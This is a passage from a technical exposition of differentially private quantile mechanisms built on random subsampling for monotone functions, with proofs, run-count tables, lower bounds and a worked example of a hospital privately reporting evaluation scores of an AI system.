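The middle row repeats the losses that the shifted inverse mechanism assigns to these answers. Each additional record one would have to remove multiplies F(ℓ) by 1 − p.

### The interleaving bound and its proof

Let Z′ be a neighbour of Z, with one record replaced by another. Brown and colleagues prove that for every monotone f and every α up to 1 − p,

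Q_Z(α(1 − p)) ≤ Q_Z′(α) ≤ Q_Z(α/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, for example, the median of f over subsamples of Z′ lies between the 0.45-quantile and the 0.56-quantile of f over subsamples of Z, however extreme the new record is.

To prove the bound, let j be the position of the record in which Z and Z′ differ. Fix any number ℓ, and call a subsample low if f is at most ℓ on it. F(ℓ) is the probability that a random subsample of Z is low, and F′(ℓ) is the same probability for Z′. We split the first according to whether the subsample contains record j:

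F(ℓ) = g + b,

where g is the probability that S is low and leaves out record j, and b is the probability that S is low and contains it.

The subsamples that leave out record j are the same for both datasets and have the same probabilities, so F′(ℓ) = g + b′, with the same g but a b′ that may differ from b.

Now take a low subsample of Z that contains record j, and remove that record from it. Because f is monotone, its value cannot rise, so the smaller subsample is also low. If the original subsample has s of the n records, the coins produce it with probability p^s · (1 − p)^(n−s). They produce the smaller one with probability p^(s−1) · (1 − p)^(n−s+1). The original is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely as the smaller one. Different originals always lead to different smaller subsamples, so we can add up the probabilities without counting anything twice:

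b ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · g.

It follows that F(ℓ) is at least g and at most g + (p/(1 − p)) · g, which equals g/(1 − p). The same argument applies to b′, so F′(ℓ) lies in the same range. Two numbers between g and g/(1 − p) differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), and hence

(1 − p) · F′(ℓ) ≤ F(ℓ) ≤ F′(ℓ)/(1 − p) for every ℓ.

Let ℓ = Q_Z′(α). Then F′(ℓ) ≥ α, so F(ℓ) ≥ (1 − p)α, and therefore Q_Z((1 − p)α) ≤ ℓ. This is the left half of the bound. Swapping the datasets and replacing α with α/(1 − p) gives the right half.

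A small example shows that no smaller factor would work. Let f count the records on which an AI system failed. Suppose that p = 0.2, that Z contains two failures, and that Z′ is Z with one of those failures replaced by a pass. A subsample contains no failures with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for Z and 0.8 for Z′. The ratio of the first probability to the second is exactly 1 − p. In the proof's terms, g is 0.64, b is 0 and b′ is 0.16, so the probability for Z is at the bottom of the permitted range and the probability for Z′ is at the top. The 0.8-quantile for Z′ and the 0.64-quantile for Z are both 0, but the 0.65-quantile for Z is 1.

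The bound also holds if neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. If Z′ lacks record j, then F′(ℓ) is g/(1 − p), the top of the range. Adding a record can therefore only lower F, to no less than 1 − p times its previous value. Replacing a record combines a removal, which can only raise F, with an addition, which can only lower it, so it changes F by no larger a factor than a single addition or removal can.

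### What random sampling replaces

The bound can also be stated as a sensitivity. Let

h(ℓ) = ln F(ℓ) / ln(1 − p),

which is the number of factors of 1 − p that make up F(ℓ). Between neighbouring datasets, h(ℓ) changes by at most 1, just like the loss in the shifted inverse mechanism. For the longest delay, the two are equal. For other monotone functions, h(ℓ) is never larger than the loss. If removing some k records brings f down to ℓ or below, a random subsample misses all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. On such a subsample f is at most ℓ, again by monotonicity, so F(ℓ) ≥ (1 − p)^k and h(ℓ) ≤ k.

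Unlike the loss, F(ℓ) can be estimated without a search, by running f on random subsamples and counting how many results are at most ℓ.

However, F describes the values of f on a fraction of the data. A count of 37 failures becomes about 4 on a tenth of the records, so the data holder would multiply each result by 10, which keeps the function monotone. The longest delay also comes out too short on subsamples, as it does on blocks, but no fixed multiplier corrects it.

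### Why the useful quantiles are low

High quantiles have no such protection. Suppose that all 2,000 delays are 5 minutes and that one of them changes to 1,440. With p = 0.1, the changed record appears in a tenth of the subsamples, where the longest delay is now 1,440. The 0.95-quantile jumps from 5 to 1,440, while every quantile up to 0.9 stays at 5. One record can change the top tenth of the distribution arbitrarily, but it can remove at most a tenth of the lower part.

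To release a value privately, the data holder will need a long list of τ quantiles, and one record must not shift the list by more than one place. Even if f is not monotone, the split into g and b shows that F and F′ differ by at most p, since neither b nor b′ can exceed p. One could therefore use levels p apart, but only 1/p of them fit between 0 and 1. A list of τ levels would then require p ≤ 1/τ, so the average subsample would be no larger than a block in subsample-and-aggregate with τ blocks.

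For monotone f, the levels can instead be 1 − p, (1 − p)², (1 − p)³ and so on. Any number of these levels fit above 0, so p can be much larger than 1/τ and each run can use much more of the data. However, the lowest level, about (1 − p)^τ, may be tiny. With p = 0.2 and τ = 40, it is about 1 in 7,500, and measuring something so rare takes a great many runs.

### The quantile-finder

The algorithm that makes the list, called the quantile-finder, works with levels slightly further apart than 1/(1 − p), because it has to estimate the quantiles from a finite number of runs. The extra distance depends on a small positive number γ, the slack. The algorithm has four steps:

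1. Set the ratio between neighbouring levels to r = (1 + γ)/(1 − p), and set η = 1/r^τ.
2. Draw m subsamples independently and run f on each.
3. For each t from 1 to τ, let q(t) be the smallest result such that at least a fraction r^t · η of the m results are no higher.
4. Return the list q(1) ≤ q(2) ≤ … ≤ q(τ).

With p = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and τ = 20, the ratio r is 7/6 and η is about 0.046. The levels rise from 5.3% for q(1) through 21% for q(10) to 86% for q(19). The last level is always 100%, so q(20) is the highest result from any run. If f is the longest delay and all delays are different, q(1) is about the 28th-longest delay in the dataset, q(10) is the 15th-longest, q(19) is the second-longest and q(20) is the longest.

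Every entry lies between the lowest and the highest value that f took on the subsamples, which is the source of the accuracy guarantees. For privacy, what matters is how the list compares with the list q′ that the same algorithm would have produced on a neighbouring dataset. Brown and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

q′(t) ≤ q(t + 1) ≤ q′(t + 2) for all t from 1 to τ − 2.

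Later proofs use the interleaving property in this form. For the longest delay, we can see directly why it holds. If one patient's delay changes from 4 minutes to 1,440, each of the long delays drops by one rank. Neighbouring entries in the list are one or two ranks apart, so a shift of one rank moves a value past at most one entry.

### How many subsamples it takes

The bound on F and F′ concerns exact probabilities, but the hospital sees only the fractions among its m results. Let F̂ be the curve of these fractions, so that F̂(ℓ) is the share of results that are at most ℓ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far this curve can stray from the true one at any point:

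Pr[the largest distance between F̂ and F is at least ζ] ≤ 2e^(−2mζ²).

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves it in about a page, apart from some technical lemmas, and slightly improves the one-sided version. The inequality requires independent draws from one distribution. The m results meet this condition for any set of patients, because the data holder tosses fresh coins for each subsample. The inequality holds however widely the results vary, so f can have an unlimited range.

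It remains to work out how small ζ has to be. Suppose that both empirical curves, F̂ for Z and F̂′ for Z′, are within ζ of the true ones. Let v be the level of q(t + 1), and let ℓ be the value of q(t + 1). We follow ℓ from the first dataset to the second:

- F̂(ℓ) ≥ v, by the definition of q(t + 1).
- F(ℓ) ≥ v − ζ, because the first empirical curve is accurate.
- F′(ℓ) ≥ (1 − p)(v − ζ), by the bound for neighbouring datasets.
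- F̂′(ℓ) ≥ (1 − p)(v − ζ) − ζ, because the second empirical curve is accurate.

For q′(t) ≤ q(t + 1), the last quantity must be at least v/r, the next level down. Without sampling error it would be (1 − p)v, which is 1 + γ times v/r. The gap between these two values is smallest at the bottom of the list, where it is still at least γη. The error terms add up to less than 2ζ, so setting ζ = γη/2 keeps them within the gap. The same calculation with the datasets exchanged gives the other half of the interleaving property.

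Either of the two curves could fail to be accurate, so the total probability of failure is at most 4e^(−mγ²η²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = 2 · ln(4/δ) / (γη)².

Brown and colleagues ask for slightly more accuracy and leave the constant open, but their formula has the same form. They choose γ = p/2. For p up to 1/4, the ratio r is then at most 1 + 2p, so 1/η = r^τ is at most e^(2pτ). Both γ and η are squared in the formula for m, which produces the growth rate in their result:

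m = O(e^(4pτ) · p^(−2) · log(1/δ)).

The exponential factor comes from the rarity of the lowest level, and p^(−2) comes from the slack. For δ = one in a million and γ = p/2, the formula for m with the exact value of η gives these numbers of runs for the hospital's 2,000 records:

| p | Average records per run | Runs for τ = 10 | Runs for τ = 20 | Runs for τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 220,000 | 1.0 million | 21 million |
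| 0.1 | 200 | 270,000 | 5.8 million | 2.8 billion |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1.8 million | 1.0 billion | 350 trillion |

Running f 5.8 million times takes about an hour and a half if each run takes a millisecond, and 67 days if each takes a second. The amount of computation depends mostly on the product pτ, so a data holder who needs a longer list can limit it by using smaller subsamples.

Setting γ = p/2 gives a simple formula, but the table's numbers would be lower with γ = 1/(τ − 1), which minimizes m. In the worst cell, this would reduce 350 trillion runs to about 20 trillion.

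The inequality is also looser than necessary here, because it allows the same error ζ at every level, although the share of results below a given value fluctuates much less when it is near zero than when it is near one half. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove a version in which the error at a low level v shrinks in proportion to √v. With their version, the number of runs would grow like 1/(γ²η) instead of 1/(γ²η²), which halves the exponent from 4pτ to 2pτ. For p = 0.1 and τ = 20, this would reduce the number of runs by a factor of about 22, apart from constants that they do not specify. Reeve proves a similar bound with explicit constants and a small additional logarithmic factor. Neither bound removes the exponential growth in pτ, and Brown and colleagues show that no method of this generality can.

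### The list itself is not private

The hospital must not publish the list. Interleaving limits how far the entries move in rank, but the entries are still exact values of f on real records. For the longest delay, q(10) might be 47 minutes because exactly one patient waited 47 minutes. If that patient's record had a different value, the list could not contain 47. Publishing the list would therefore violate differential privacy, even if the neighbour's list has 46 in the same place. A further random step has to choose a value from the list in a way that hides such differences. The small chance that the lists do not interleave becomes part of the δ in the final guarantee.

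### How this differs from privacy amplification

Random subsampling has another well-known use in differential privacy, and it is easy to confuse the two. In privacy amplification by subsampling, the data holder starts with a mechanism that is already private and runs it on a random part of the data. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, define amplification by the fact that the new mechanism has better privacy parameters than the original. If the original is (ε, δ)-differentially private and each record enters the subsample independently with probability p, the new one is (ε′, pδ)-differentially private with

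ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and p = 0.1, ε′ is about 0.16. The proof in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) also splits the subsamples by whether they contain the differing record, but it compares the two parts using the privacy of the original mechanism. Brown and colleagues use monotonicity instead; their f is an ordinary deterministic function with no privacy guarantee to amplify.

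Subsampling alone would not make such a function private. If the hospital published the exact value of f on one random subsample, the differing record would be absent with probability 1 − p, and the output would then be the same for both datasets. This gives a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = p. With p = 0.1, a patient would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the subsample, where they would have no protection.

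Amplification is a standard part of training machine-learning models privately. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent, each training step adds noise to a calculation on a small random batch of examples. The guarantee for a single step is fairly weak, and amplification strengthens it enough to allow many steps. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) explains that this analysis assumes nobody learns the size of each batch. When many devices send contributions to a server, the server can count the messages, so the paper proposes adding a random number of dummy contributions.

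The interleaving property does not need this secrecy. Its proof requires only that the empirical curve for each dataset is accurate, which is just as likely if both datasets use the same coin tosses. The lists would therefore still interleave with probability at least 1 − δ if an observer knew which positions in the dataset went into each subsample, but the values of f on the subsamples must stay secret.

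*Individualized Privacy Accounting via Subsampling with Applications in Combinatorial Optimization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) starts with mechanisms that are private in only one direction. Adding a record can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε₀, but may lower it by any amount, even to zero. Running such a mechanism on a random subsample also limits how far the probability can fall. The added record is left out with probability 1 − p, so every output keeps at least that share of its earlier probability. The subsampled mechanism is ε-differentially private, where e^ε is the larger of 1/(1 − p) and 1 + p(e^ε₀ − 1). The paper applies this to algorithms that repeatedly choose the best next item, for example to pick a fixed number of items that together are worth the most to a group of users. Its privacy proofs for these algorithms also require scores that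 never fall when a record is added.

The factor 1/(1 − p) appears in both results for the same reason. For a monotone f, adding a record can never make the event "f is at most ℓ" more likely, so f has the one-sided property with ε₀ = 0 for events of this form. Subsampling then gives the two-sided bound on F. Differential privacy requires a two-sided bound for every event, but monotonicity does not give the one-sided property that this argument needs for events such as "f is exactly 47".

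## From a list of quantiles to a private answer, and what it costs

The quantile-finder produces a list q(1) ≤ … ≤ q(τ) that the hospital has to keep secret. Brown and colleagues give two mechanisms that turn the list into a number the hospital can publish. Median-of-quantiles picks a value near the middle of the list, and it requires a function f with finitely many possible values. Average-of-quantiles allows an unlimited range, but the hospital must say in advance how closely the results on different subsamples should agree. If they don't, the mechanism may return no answer.

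### Median-of-quantiles

Let κ be the number of values that f can take, and let β be the probability of an inaccurate answer that the hospital is willing to accept. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Set τ = (4/ε) · ln(κ/β), rounded up to an even number.
2. Run the quantile-finder to get q(1), …, q(τ).
3. Give each possible value y the score −|rank(y) − τ/2|, where rank(y) is the number of list entries that are at most y.
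4. Pick a value with the exponential mechanism, so that y has probability proportional to exp(ε · score(y)/2), and publish it.

Step 4 is private if changing one record changes every score by at most 1, and this bound follows from interleaving. If q′ is the list from a neighbouring dataset, the interleaving proof gives q′(i) ≤ q(i + 1) and q(i) ≤ q′(i + 1) for every i from 1 to τ − 1. Suppose y has rank r in q. Then q′(r − 1) ≤ q(r) ≤ y, so at least r − 1 entries of q′ are at most y. The rank of y therefore falls by at most 1 from q to q′, and exchanging the lists shows that it also rises by at most 1. Both limits hold however much the changed record affects f.

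The lists interleave with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they do, the exponential mechanism guarantees ε-differential privacy. The whole procedure is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private.

The score needs its minus sign because the exponential mechanism favours high scores. Without it, the mechanism would favour the values furthest from the middle of the list. The answers would be useless but just as private, because the sign has no effect on how much one record can change a score, so checking the privacy proof alone would not catch the mistake. One example in OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, instead uses the distance itself as the score and sets the mechanism to choose the smallest.

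### When many quantiles are equal

Ties cause the same problem here as in the shifted inverse mechanism. If the statistic is the longest delay in whole minutes, there are 1,441 possible values. With ε = 1 and β = 5%, τ is then 42 and the target rank is 21. If all 2,000 delays are 5 minutes, every entry in the list is 5. Values below 5 have rank 0 and all others have rank 42, so every possible value is 21 places from the target. The mechanism would therefore publish a random whole number between 0 and 1,440.

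The proof by Brown and colleagues does not discuss ties, but the correction that *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* describes for the shifted inverse mechanism also works here, with counts of list entries in place of counts of removals:

score(y) = −max{τ/2 − #(entries ≤ y), #(entries < y) − τ/2}.

Each count changes by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, so the score does too. In the example, the value 5 now scores 21 and every other value scores −21. The probability of publishing anything other than 5 is about one in a million.

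OpenDP's *fn make_quantile_score_candidates* handles ties differently, leaving entries equal to the candidate out of the total. For a median, this amounts to comparing the number of entries below the candidate with the number above it. The value 5 again scores best, but its lead is half as large, and the mechanism would publish it with about 96% probability.

With the correction from the shifted inverse mechanism, the accuracy proof is short. The middle entry q(τ/2) always has a score of at least 0. By the general bound for the exponential mechanism, the published value falls short of the best score by (2/ε) · ln(κ/β) or more with probability at most β. This shortfall is exactly τ/2. So with probability at least 1 − β, at least one list entry is no higher than the published value and at least one is no lower. Hence

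min f(Sᵢ) ≤ published value ≤ max f(Sᵢ),

where S₁, S₂, … are the subsamples that the quantile-finder drew. Brown and colleagues' proof places the value in the middle half of the list, between q(τ/4) and q(3τ/4). The exponential mechanism's bound would guarantee that only for a list twice as long, but their theorem claims only the wider range.

If all delays differ and p = 0.1, the middle entry is about the 31st-longest delay among the 2,000 patients, and q(1) is about the 60th-longest. The published number therefore has a 95% chance of being between the longest delay and the 60th-longest. The shifted inverse mechanism did better, with a range ending at the 43rd-longest, but median-of-quantiles is meant for functions on which that mechanism is too slow.

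The length of the list depends on κ and β but not on δ, which only affects the number of subsamples. Reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion almost doubles that number. The hospital can reduce the number of runs much more by rounding. If it reports delays in steps of ten minutes, f is still monotone and has 145 possible values, so τ falls from 42 to 32. With p = 0.1, this reduces the runs by a factor of about 22.

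### Average-of-quantiles

Some statistics have no natural list of possible values. For these, the hospital chooses a width α, and the mechanism first checks privately whether enough of the list fits into an interval of that width:

1. Set ε₁ = ε/2, δ₁ = δ/3 and τ = (16/ε₁) · ln(1/δ₁).
2. Run the quantile-finder with this τ and with δ₁ in place of δ.
3. Let c be the smallest positive whole number for which q(τ − c) − q(c) ≤ α.
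4. Add to c Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₁, truncated at ±τ/8. If the result is above τ/4 − 1, refuse to answer.
5. Otherwise, average the τ/4 entries that follow q(c), add Laplace noise of scale 16α/(τε₁), truncated at ±α, and publish the result.

The number c is how far the mechanism must trim the list at each end before the remaining entries lie within α of one another. One record changes c by at most 1, because if the entries from q(c) to q(τ − c) lie within α of one another, interleaving puts the entries of q′ from c + 1 to τ − c − 1 in the same range. Noise of scale 1/ε₁ is therefore enough to keep the decision in step 4 private.

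Step 5 is private if one record moves the average by at most 16α/τ. To see why it does, let g(1), g(2), … be the τ/4 entries that the mechanism averages for one dataset, and g′(1), g′(2), … those for its neighbour. The starting points differ by at most one place and the lists interleave, so

g(i) ≤ g′(i + 2) and g′(i) ≤ g(i + 2).

We compare the sums by pairing g(1) with g′(3), g(2) with g′(4), and so on. In each pair, the entry from g is no larger. This leaves the two highest entries of g and the two lowest entries of g′ unpaired. If c is at most 3τ/8 for both datasets, each group of averaged entries lies inside its core and so has a width of at most α. The groups also overlap, so no entry of g exceeds an entry of g′ by more than 2α. The unpaired entries therefore add at most 4α to the difference between the sums. Dividing by τ/4, the number of entries in each average, gives 16α/τ.

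This argument fails if c is above 3τ/8 for either dataset, but then c is above 3τ/8 − 1 for both. The noise in step 4 can lower c by at most τ/8, so the result is above τ/4 − 1 and the mechanism returns no answer on either dataset. The noise must be truncated because ordinary Laplace noise would occasionally lower c enough for the mechanism to release an unstable average.

The decision and the average each use ε₁ and δ₁, and the chance that the lists do not interleave adds another δ₁, for a total of ε and δ. This privacy guarantee holds for any α the hospital chooses, so a bad guess affects only accuracy. If α is too small, the mechanism will probably return no answer; if it is too large, the hospital adds more noise than necessary. For δ = one in a million, the noise scale is about α/15.

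When the results on all subsamples lie within α of one another, the mechanism always answers, and its answer is at most α below the lowest result and at most α above the highest. This guarantee holds with certainty, unlike the one for median-of-quantiles.

The constants are large, however. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the list has about 480 entries. Even with p = 0.01, when each run uses only about 20 of the hospital's 2,000 records, the formula from the previous section requires more than 2 trillion runs.

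### What the answer is close to

Both guarantees compare the published value with f on subsamples of about pn records, where n is the size of the dataset. Neither ensures that the published value is close to f on all n records.

Suppose the hospital releases its count of 37 missed drug interactions using median-of-quantiles with p = 0.1, ε = 1 and β = 5%, and multiplies each subsample's result by ten. There are 2,001 possible counts, so τ is 44. The levels shrink by a constant factor from one entry in the list to the next, so the middle entry is at level (6/7)²², or about 3.4%, well below the median of the subsample results. About 2% of subsamples contain none of the 37 misses, and about 10% contain at most one. The middle entry is therefore one miss, or 10 after multiplication, and the hospital would publish that number with a probability of about 97%. Its earlier release of the same count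 with Laplace noise, also at ε = 1, was 36.

The guarantee is useful when f gives nearly the same result on almost every subsample of that size. A regression coefficient can behave like this if each subsample has many more records than the regression has variables. Proving that f behaves this way requires assumptions about where the records came from. Brown and colleagues assume that the records are drawn independently from one distribution, and that f divided by the number of records comes within α of a fixed number ν once the sample is large enough. The published value, scaled in the same way, then estimates ν. The privacy guarantee does not depend on these assumptions.

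### Trading records for computing time

Let N be the number of records that f needs for a good answer without privacy, and let

k = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

Subsample-and-aggregate needs about k blocks of N records each. The list in average-of-quantiles also has a length of order k, but each run can use a fraction p of the data that is much larger than 1/k. If the hospital sets p = t/k for some number t, then a subsample contains N records when

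n = N · k/t.

The number of runs grows exponentially with pτ, which is now of order t. So the hospital needs fewer records by a factor of t, but the computing time grows by a factor of e^O(t). The trade-off is the same for median-of-quantiles, with κ/β in place of 1/δ.

The table compares this with the earlier methods. It leaves out constant factors, including those in exponents, and smaller terms. k′ stands for (1/ε) · ln(κ/β), and poly(k) for some fixed power of k.

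| Method | Functions | Records needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsample-and-aggregate | any | N · k | k |
| Linder and colleagues | any | N + k | n^k |
| Steinke and Steinke | any | N · k/t | n^k, with about e^t runs of f |
| Fang and colleagues | monotone, κ values | N + k′ | n^k′ |
| Brown and colleagues, t up to k | monotone | N · k/t | e^t · poly(k) |
| The same with t = ln k | monotone | N · k/ln k | poly(k) |
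| The same with t = k | monotone | N + k | (1/δ)^(1/ε) · poly(k) |

The paper's title comes from the choice t = ln k, which makes e^t equal to k, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. The saving is modest, since for δ = one in a million, ln k is about 2.6 at ε = 1 and 4.9 at ε = 0.1. Choosing t = k instead would take a million times poly(k) steps at ε = 1, and 10^60 times poly(k) at ε = 0.1. The entry N + k also omits a constant. The theorems require p to be below 1/4, so a run uses less than a quarter of the records on average, and the hospital needs at least 4N of them.

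Steinke and Steinke's covering designs achieve almost the same saving with a similar number of runs, and they don't require f to be monotone. The advantage of assuming monotonicity is therefore faster processing of the results.

One could also try to speed up the method of Linder and colleagues by running it on a random subset of the data and using privacy amplification to make up for the smaller sample. Brown and colleagues work this out as a comparison and find that, for the same number of records, the computing time is about N^t instead of e^t. With N = 400 and t = 3, that is 64 million instead of 20, ignoring constant factors.

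The table omits some terms that matter for simple statistics. The number of records must also be at least of order k/α², and this term does not shrink as t grows, because the accuracy proof requires every run to be accurate and the number of runs grows exponentially with t. Subsample-and-aggregate has the same term. For a pass rate, which is an average of zeros and ones, N is practically zero and k/α² accounts for most of the records required, so the new method has no advantage. It helps with statistics that need many records to be meaningful, such as a regression with many variables.

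### Why no method can use far fewer runs

Brown and colleagues prove that black-box methods cannot avoid the exponential factor. They construct monotone functions on which a method with too few runs cannot be both private and accurate.

Take an enormous set of possible records and hide two large random groups in it, A and B, that have no records in common. Choose two secret numbers, a from the lower half of the range 1 to κ and b from the upper half. Then define f as follows:

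- f = 0 on any dataset with fewer than N records.
- f = a if there are at least N records and all of them are in A.
- f = b if all of them are in A or B and at least one is in B.
- f = κ if any record is outside both groups.

Adding a record can only move a dataset down this list, to a higher value, so f is monotone.

The accuracy requirement is weak. If f has the same value on every sample of N or more records from some distribution, then the mechanism, given n = N/p records from that distribution, must return an answer within 1/2 of that value with probability at least 1 − β. It must therefore answer a on data from A and b on data from B.

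The dataset X′ consists of n records from A. The dataset X is the same except that τ of its records come from B, where τ is a small constant times (1/ε) · ln min(κ/β, ε/δ). τ is of the same order as the length of the lists above.

On X′ the mechanism has almost no chance of determining b, because it has no record from B and the set of possible records is too large to guess one correctly. It therefore outputs b with probability at most about min(β, 2/κ).

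On X, f equals b for every subset of at least N records that includes one of the τ records from B. The mechanism would see the same answers on a dataset drawn entirely from B, where it has to answer b. To notice any difference, it must run f on a large enough subset that misses all τ of them, and it doesn't know which records they are. A subset of N = pn records misses them all with probability at most

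(1 − p)^τ ≤ e^(−pτ).

For example, if 40 of 2,000 records come from B, a subset of 200 records contains none of them about once in 70 attempts, and a subset of 1,000 records less than once in a trillion. If a mechanism makes far fewer than e^(pτ) runs, almost certainly every subset it draws will include records from B, so it will answer b with probability close to 1 − β or higher.

But X and X′ differ in only τ records. Group privacy therefore requires

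Pr[answer b on X] ≤ e^(ετ) · (Pr[answer b on X′] + δ/ε).

The constant in τ is small enough that the right-hand side is at most 1/2. But the left-hand side is greater than 1/2 because β is less than 1/4, which is a contradiction. Any private and accurate mechanism must therefore make at least e^Ω(pτ) runs on some of these functions, where Ω omits a constant factor.

Brown and colleagues show that a mechanism can't do better by choosing each subset based on earlier results. They use a technique from property testing, a field that studies what one can learn about a function from few evaluations. Until a run hits a revealing subset, every answer is predictable, so choosing all the subsets at the start would work just as well.

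The quantity (1 − p)^τ is also roughly the lowest level in the quantile-finder's list, so every other black-box method has to find events about as rare as those that make the quantile-finder slow. The lower bound matches the quantile-finder's number of runs only up to the constant in the exponent, but that constant makes a large practical difference. For pτ = 4, e^(pτ) is 55 and e^(4pτ) is about 9 million. The lower bound also doesn't apply to functions whose structure one can exploit, such as a count or a maximum.

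### Three statistical uses

Brown and colleagues apply the mechanisms to three problems in statistics, one of which is estimating an eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This matrix describes how d measurements vary together, and its eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions. If the records' contributions are summed rather than averaged, a new record can increase the variation in some direction but never reduce it, so each eigenvalue is monotone. Running average-of-quantiles on the logarithm of the eigenvalue turns a fixed error in the logarithm into a percentage error in the eigenvalue. To estimate the eigenvalue within a fraction α of its true value, the mechanism needs about d · k/(α²t) records, while subsample-and-aggregate needs t times as many.

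An older, specialised estimator by Gavin Brown, Samuel Hopkins and Adam Smith can still be better. By their own comparison, it needs about d/α² + d/(αε) + d · k records. For ε = 1, δ = one in a million, α = 10% and t = 3, it needs about 124 · d records and the new method needs 460 · d, ignoring constants in both.

Another use is to estimate the smallest loss that any model of a given type can achieve on the data. In a linear regression with squared errors, this is the variation the variables cannot explain. Each record adds a loss of zero or more to every candidate model's total, so the smallest total never falls when a record is added. If the hospital only wants to know whether the loss exceeds a threshold, it can use median-of-quantiles with two possible values, which keeps the list short.

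A computer often finds the minimum only approximately, and small errors can break monotonicity. If the computed loss is never too low and at most γ too high, adding γ for each record in the subsample restores monotonicity. The amount added is then at least γ greater for a larger subsample than for a smaller one, which covers the error. Subtracting γpn, the average amount added, from every result keeps the estimate centred.

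The remaining use is testing the sign of a single coefficient in a regression with d variables, such as the effect of age on the alarm delay when other variables are held fixed. The coefficient is not monotone, because adding a record can raise or lower it. Brown and colleagues instead compare the smallest achievable losses when the coefficient is restricted to clearly negative values, to values near zero, and to clearly positive values. Each of these losses is monotone. The mechanism estimates all three privately, using a third of the privacy budget for each, and reports the range with the lowest estimated loss.

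To estimate the coefficient's size, they divide its possible values into many small intervals. Splitting the privacy budget among them would leave too little for each, so they use a selection method by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar (2019). It releases only the best of many private candidates, and its privacy loss is three times that of a single candidate, regardless of the number of candidates.

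The main part of the data requirement for the sign test is d · k/t, again t times less than for subsample-and-aggregate. Another term hardly depends on d but grows like 1/α⁴, where α is the precision, so the sign test needs less data only when there are many variables and the effect is not too small. Brown and colleagues prove that linear regression meets their conditions when the variables and errors are normally distributed and the linear model is correct.

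All these results are theorems. Brown and colleagues report no experiments. Their formulas leave most constants unspecified, so a hospital cannot use them to calculate how many patients it would need.

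## Which evaluation scores are monotone, and what happens when one is not

Both mechanisms in the previous section require f to be monotone, meaning that adding a record to any dataset never lowers f. Brown and colleagues warn that the literature uses "monotone" for several different properties, so a paper that calls a statistic monotone may mean a different one.

When a hospital tests a finished AI system, it is usually easy to tell whether the score is monotone. The system doesn't change during the test, so each record has a fixed result, and the hospital only has to check whether adding a record could ever lower the score.

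| Score | Monotone? | What one more record does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures, or of successes | yes | adds 0 or 1 |
| Either count divided by a fixed public number | yes | adds 0 or a fixed amount |
| Total harm or cost | yes | adds zero or more |
| Worst severity | yes | raises the maximum or leaves it alone |
| Number of distinct failure types | yes | adds any types not seen before |
| Smallest total loss over a class of models | yes | adds zero or more to every model's total |
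| Failures divided by the subsample's own size | no | a pass turns 1 in 10 into 1 in 11 |
| Median delay | no | a short delay can lower it |
| Failures of system A minus failures of system B | no | a record that only B fails lowers it by 1 |
| F1 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) | no | a false alarm lowers it |
| Area under the ROC curve | no | a positive case ranked below the negatives lowers it |
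| Calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual frequency) | no | a record can cancel an earlier error |

Calibration error is the least obvious of the non-monotone scores. It can rise or fall as records are added. Suppose a system states 80% confidence on every record and is right on four out of five, so its calibration error is zero. If we add a record it gets wrong, it is right on four out of six, and the error rises to about 13 percentage points. If we then add four records it gets right, it is right on eight out of ten, and the error returns to zero.

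A score that can only fall as records are added becomes monotone when negated. One example is the lowest confidence a system gave to any correct diagnosis, since a new record can lower this minimum but never raise it. The mechanisms are designed to return low values of the negated score, which are high values of the original, so the published minimum will tend to be too high. As with the longest delay, this error makes the system look safer than it is.

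Whether a pass rate is monotone depends on its denominator. It is monotone if the hospital divides the passes in each subsample by 2,000, the public size of the whole test set, and then by p to make up for the missing records. Brown and colleagues treat average losses in this way. The disadvantage is that subsamples vary in size. With p = 0.1, a subsample has 200 records, give or take 13, so even a system that never fails would have "pass rates" mostly between 93% and 107%. Low quantiles come from the smaller subsamples. If the hospital ran median-of-quantiles on the 1,963 records without a missed drug interaction, with the same settings as in the previous section, it would publish a number around 1,700, which implies about 300 misses when there were 37. Run on the misses themselves, the same mechanism would most likely publish 10. Both counts are monotone and both releases are private, but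 the first makes the system look worse than it is and the second makes it look better.

The number of distinct failure types is monotone only if each record's types come from a fixed scheme. If an analyst reads all the failures and then sorts them into groups, one more record might lead the analyst to merge two groups, which would lower the number. Even with a fixed scheme, a subsample will usually miss the rare types, and no multiplier can restore them. Knop and Steinke (2023) give a specialised method that does better in *Counting Distinct Elements Under Person-Level Differential Privacy*. They point out that the count has sensitivity 1 if each person contributes one item, and unlimited sensitivity if a person can contribute any number. Their method keeps at most ℓ items per person, chosen to make the count as large as possible, and adds Laplace noise of scale ℓ/ε. It chooses ℓ privately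 and subtracts a margin, so the result is very likely a lower bound on the true count. At ε = 1, the median result was 98,670 for a collection of film reviews with 98,726 different words, and 1,319 for a smaller one with 1,450.

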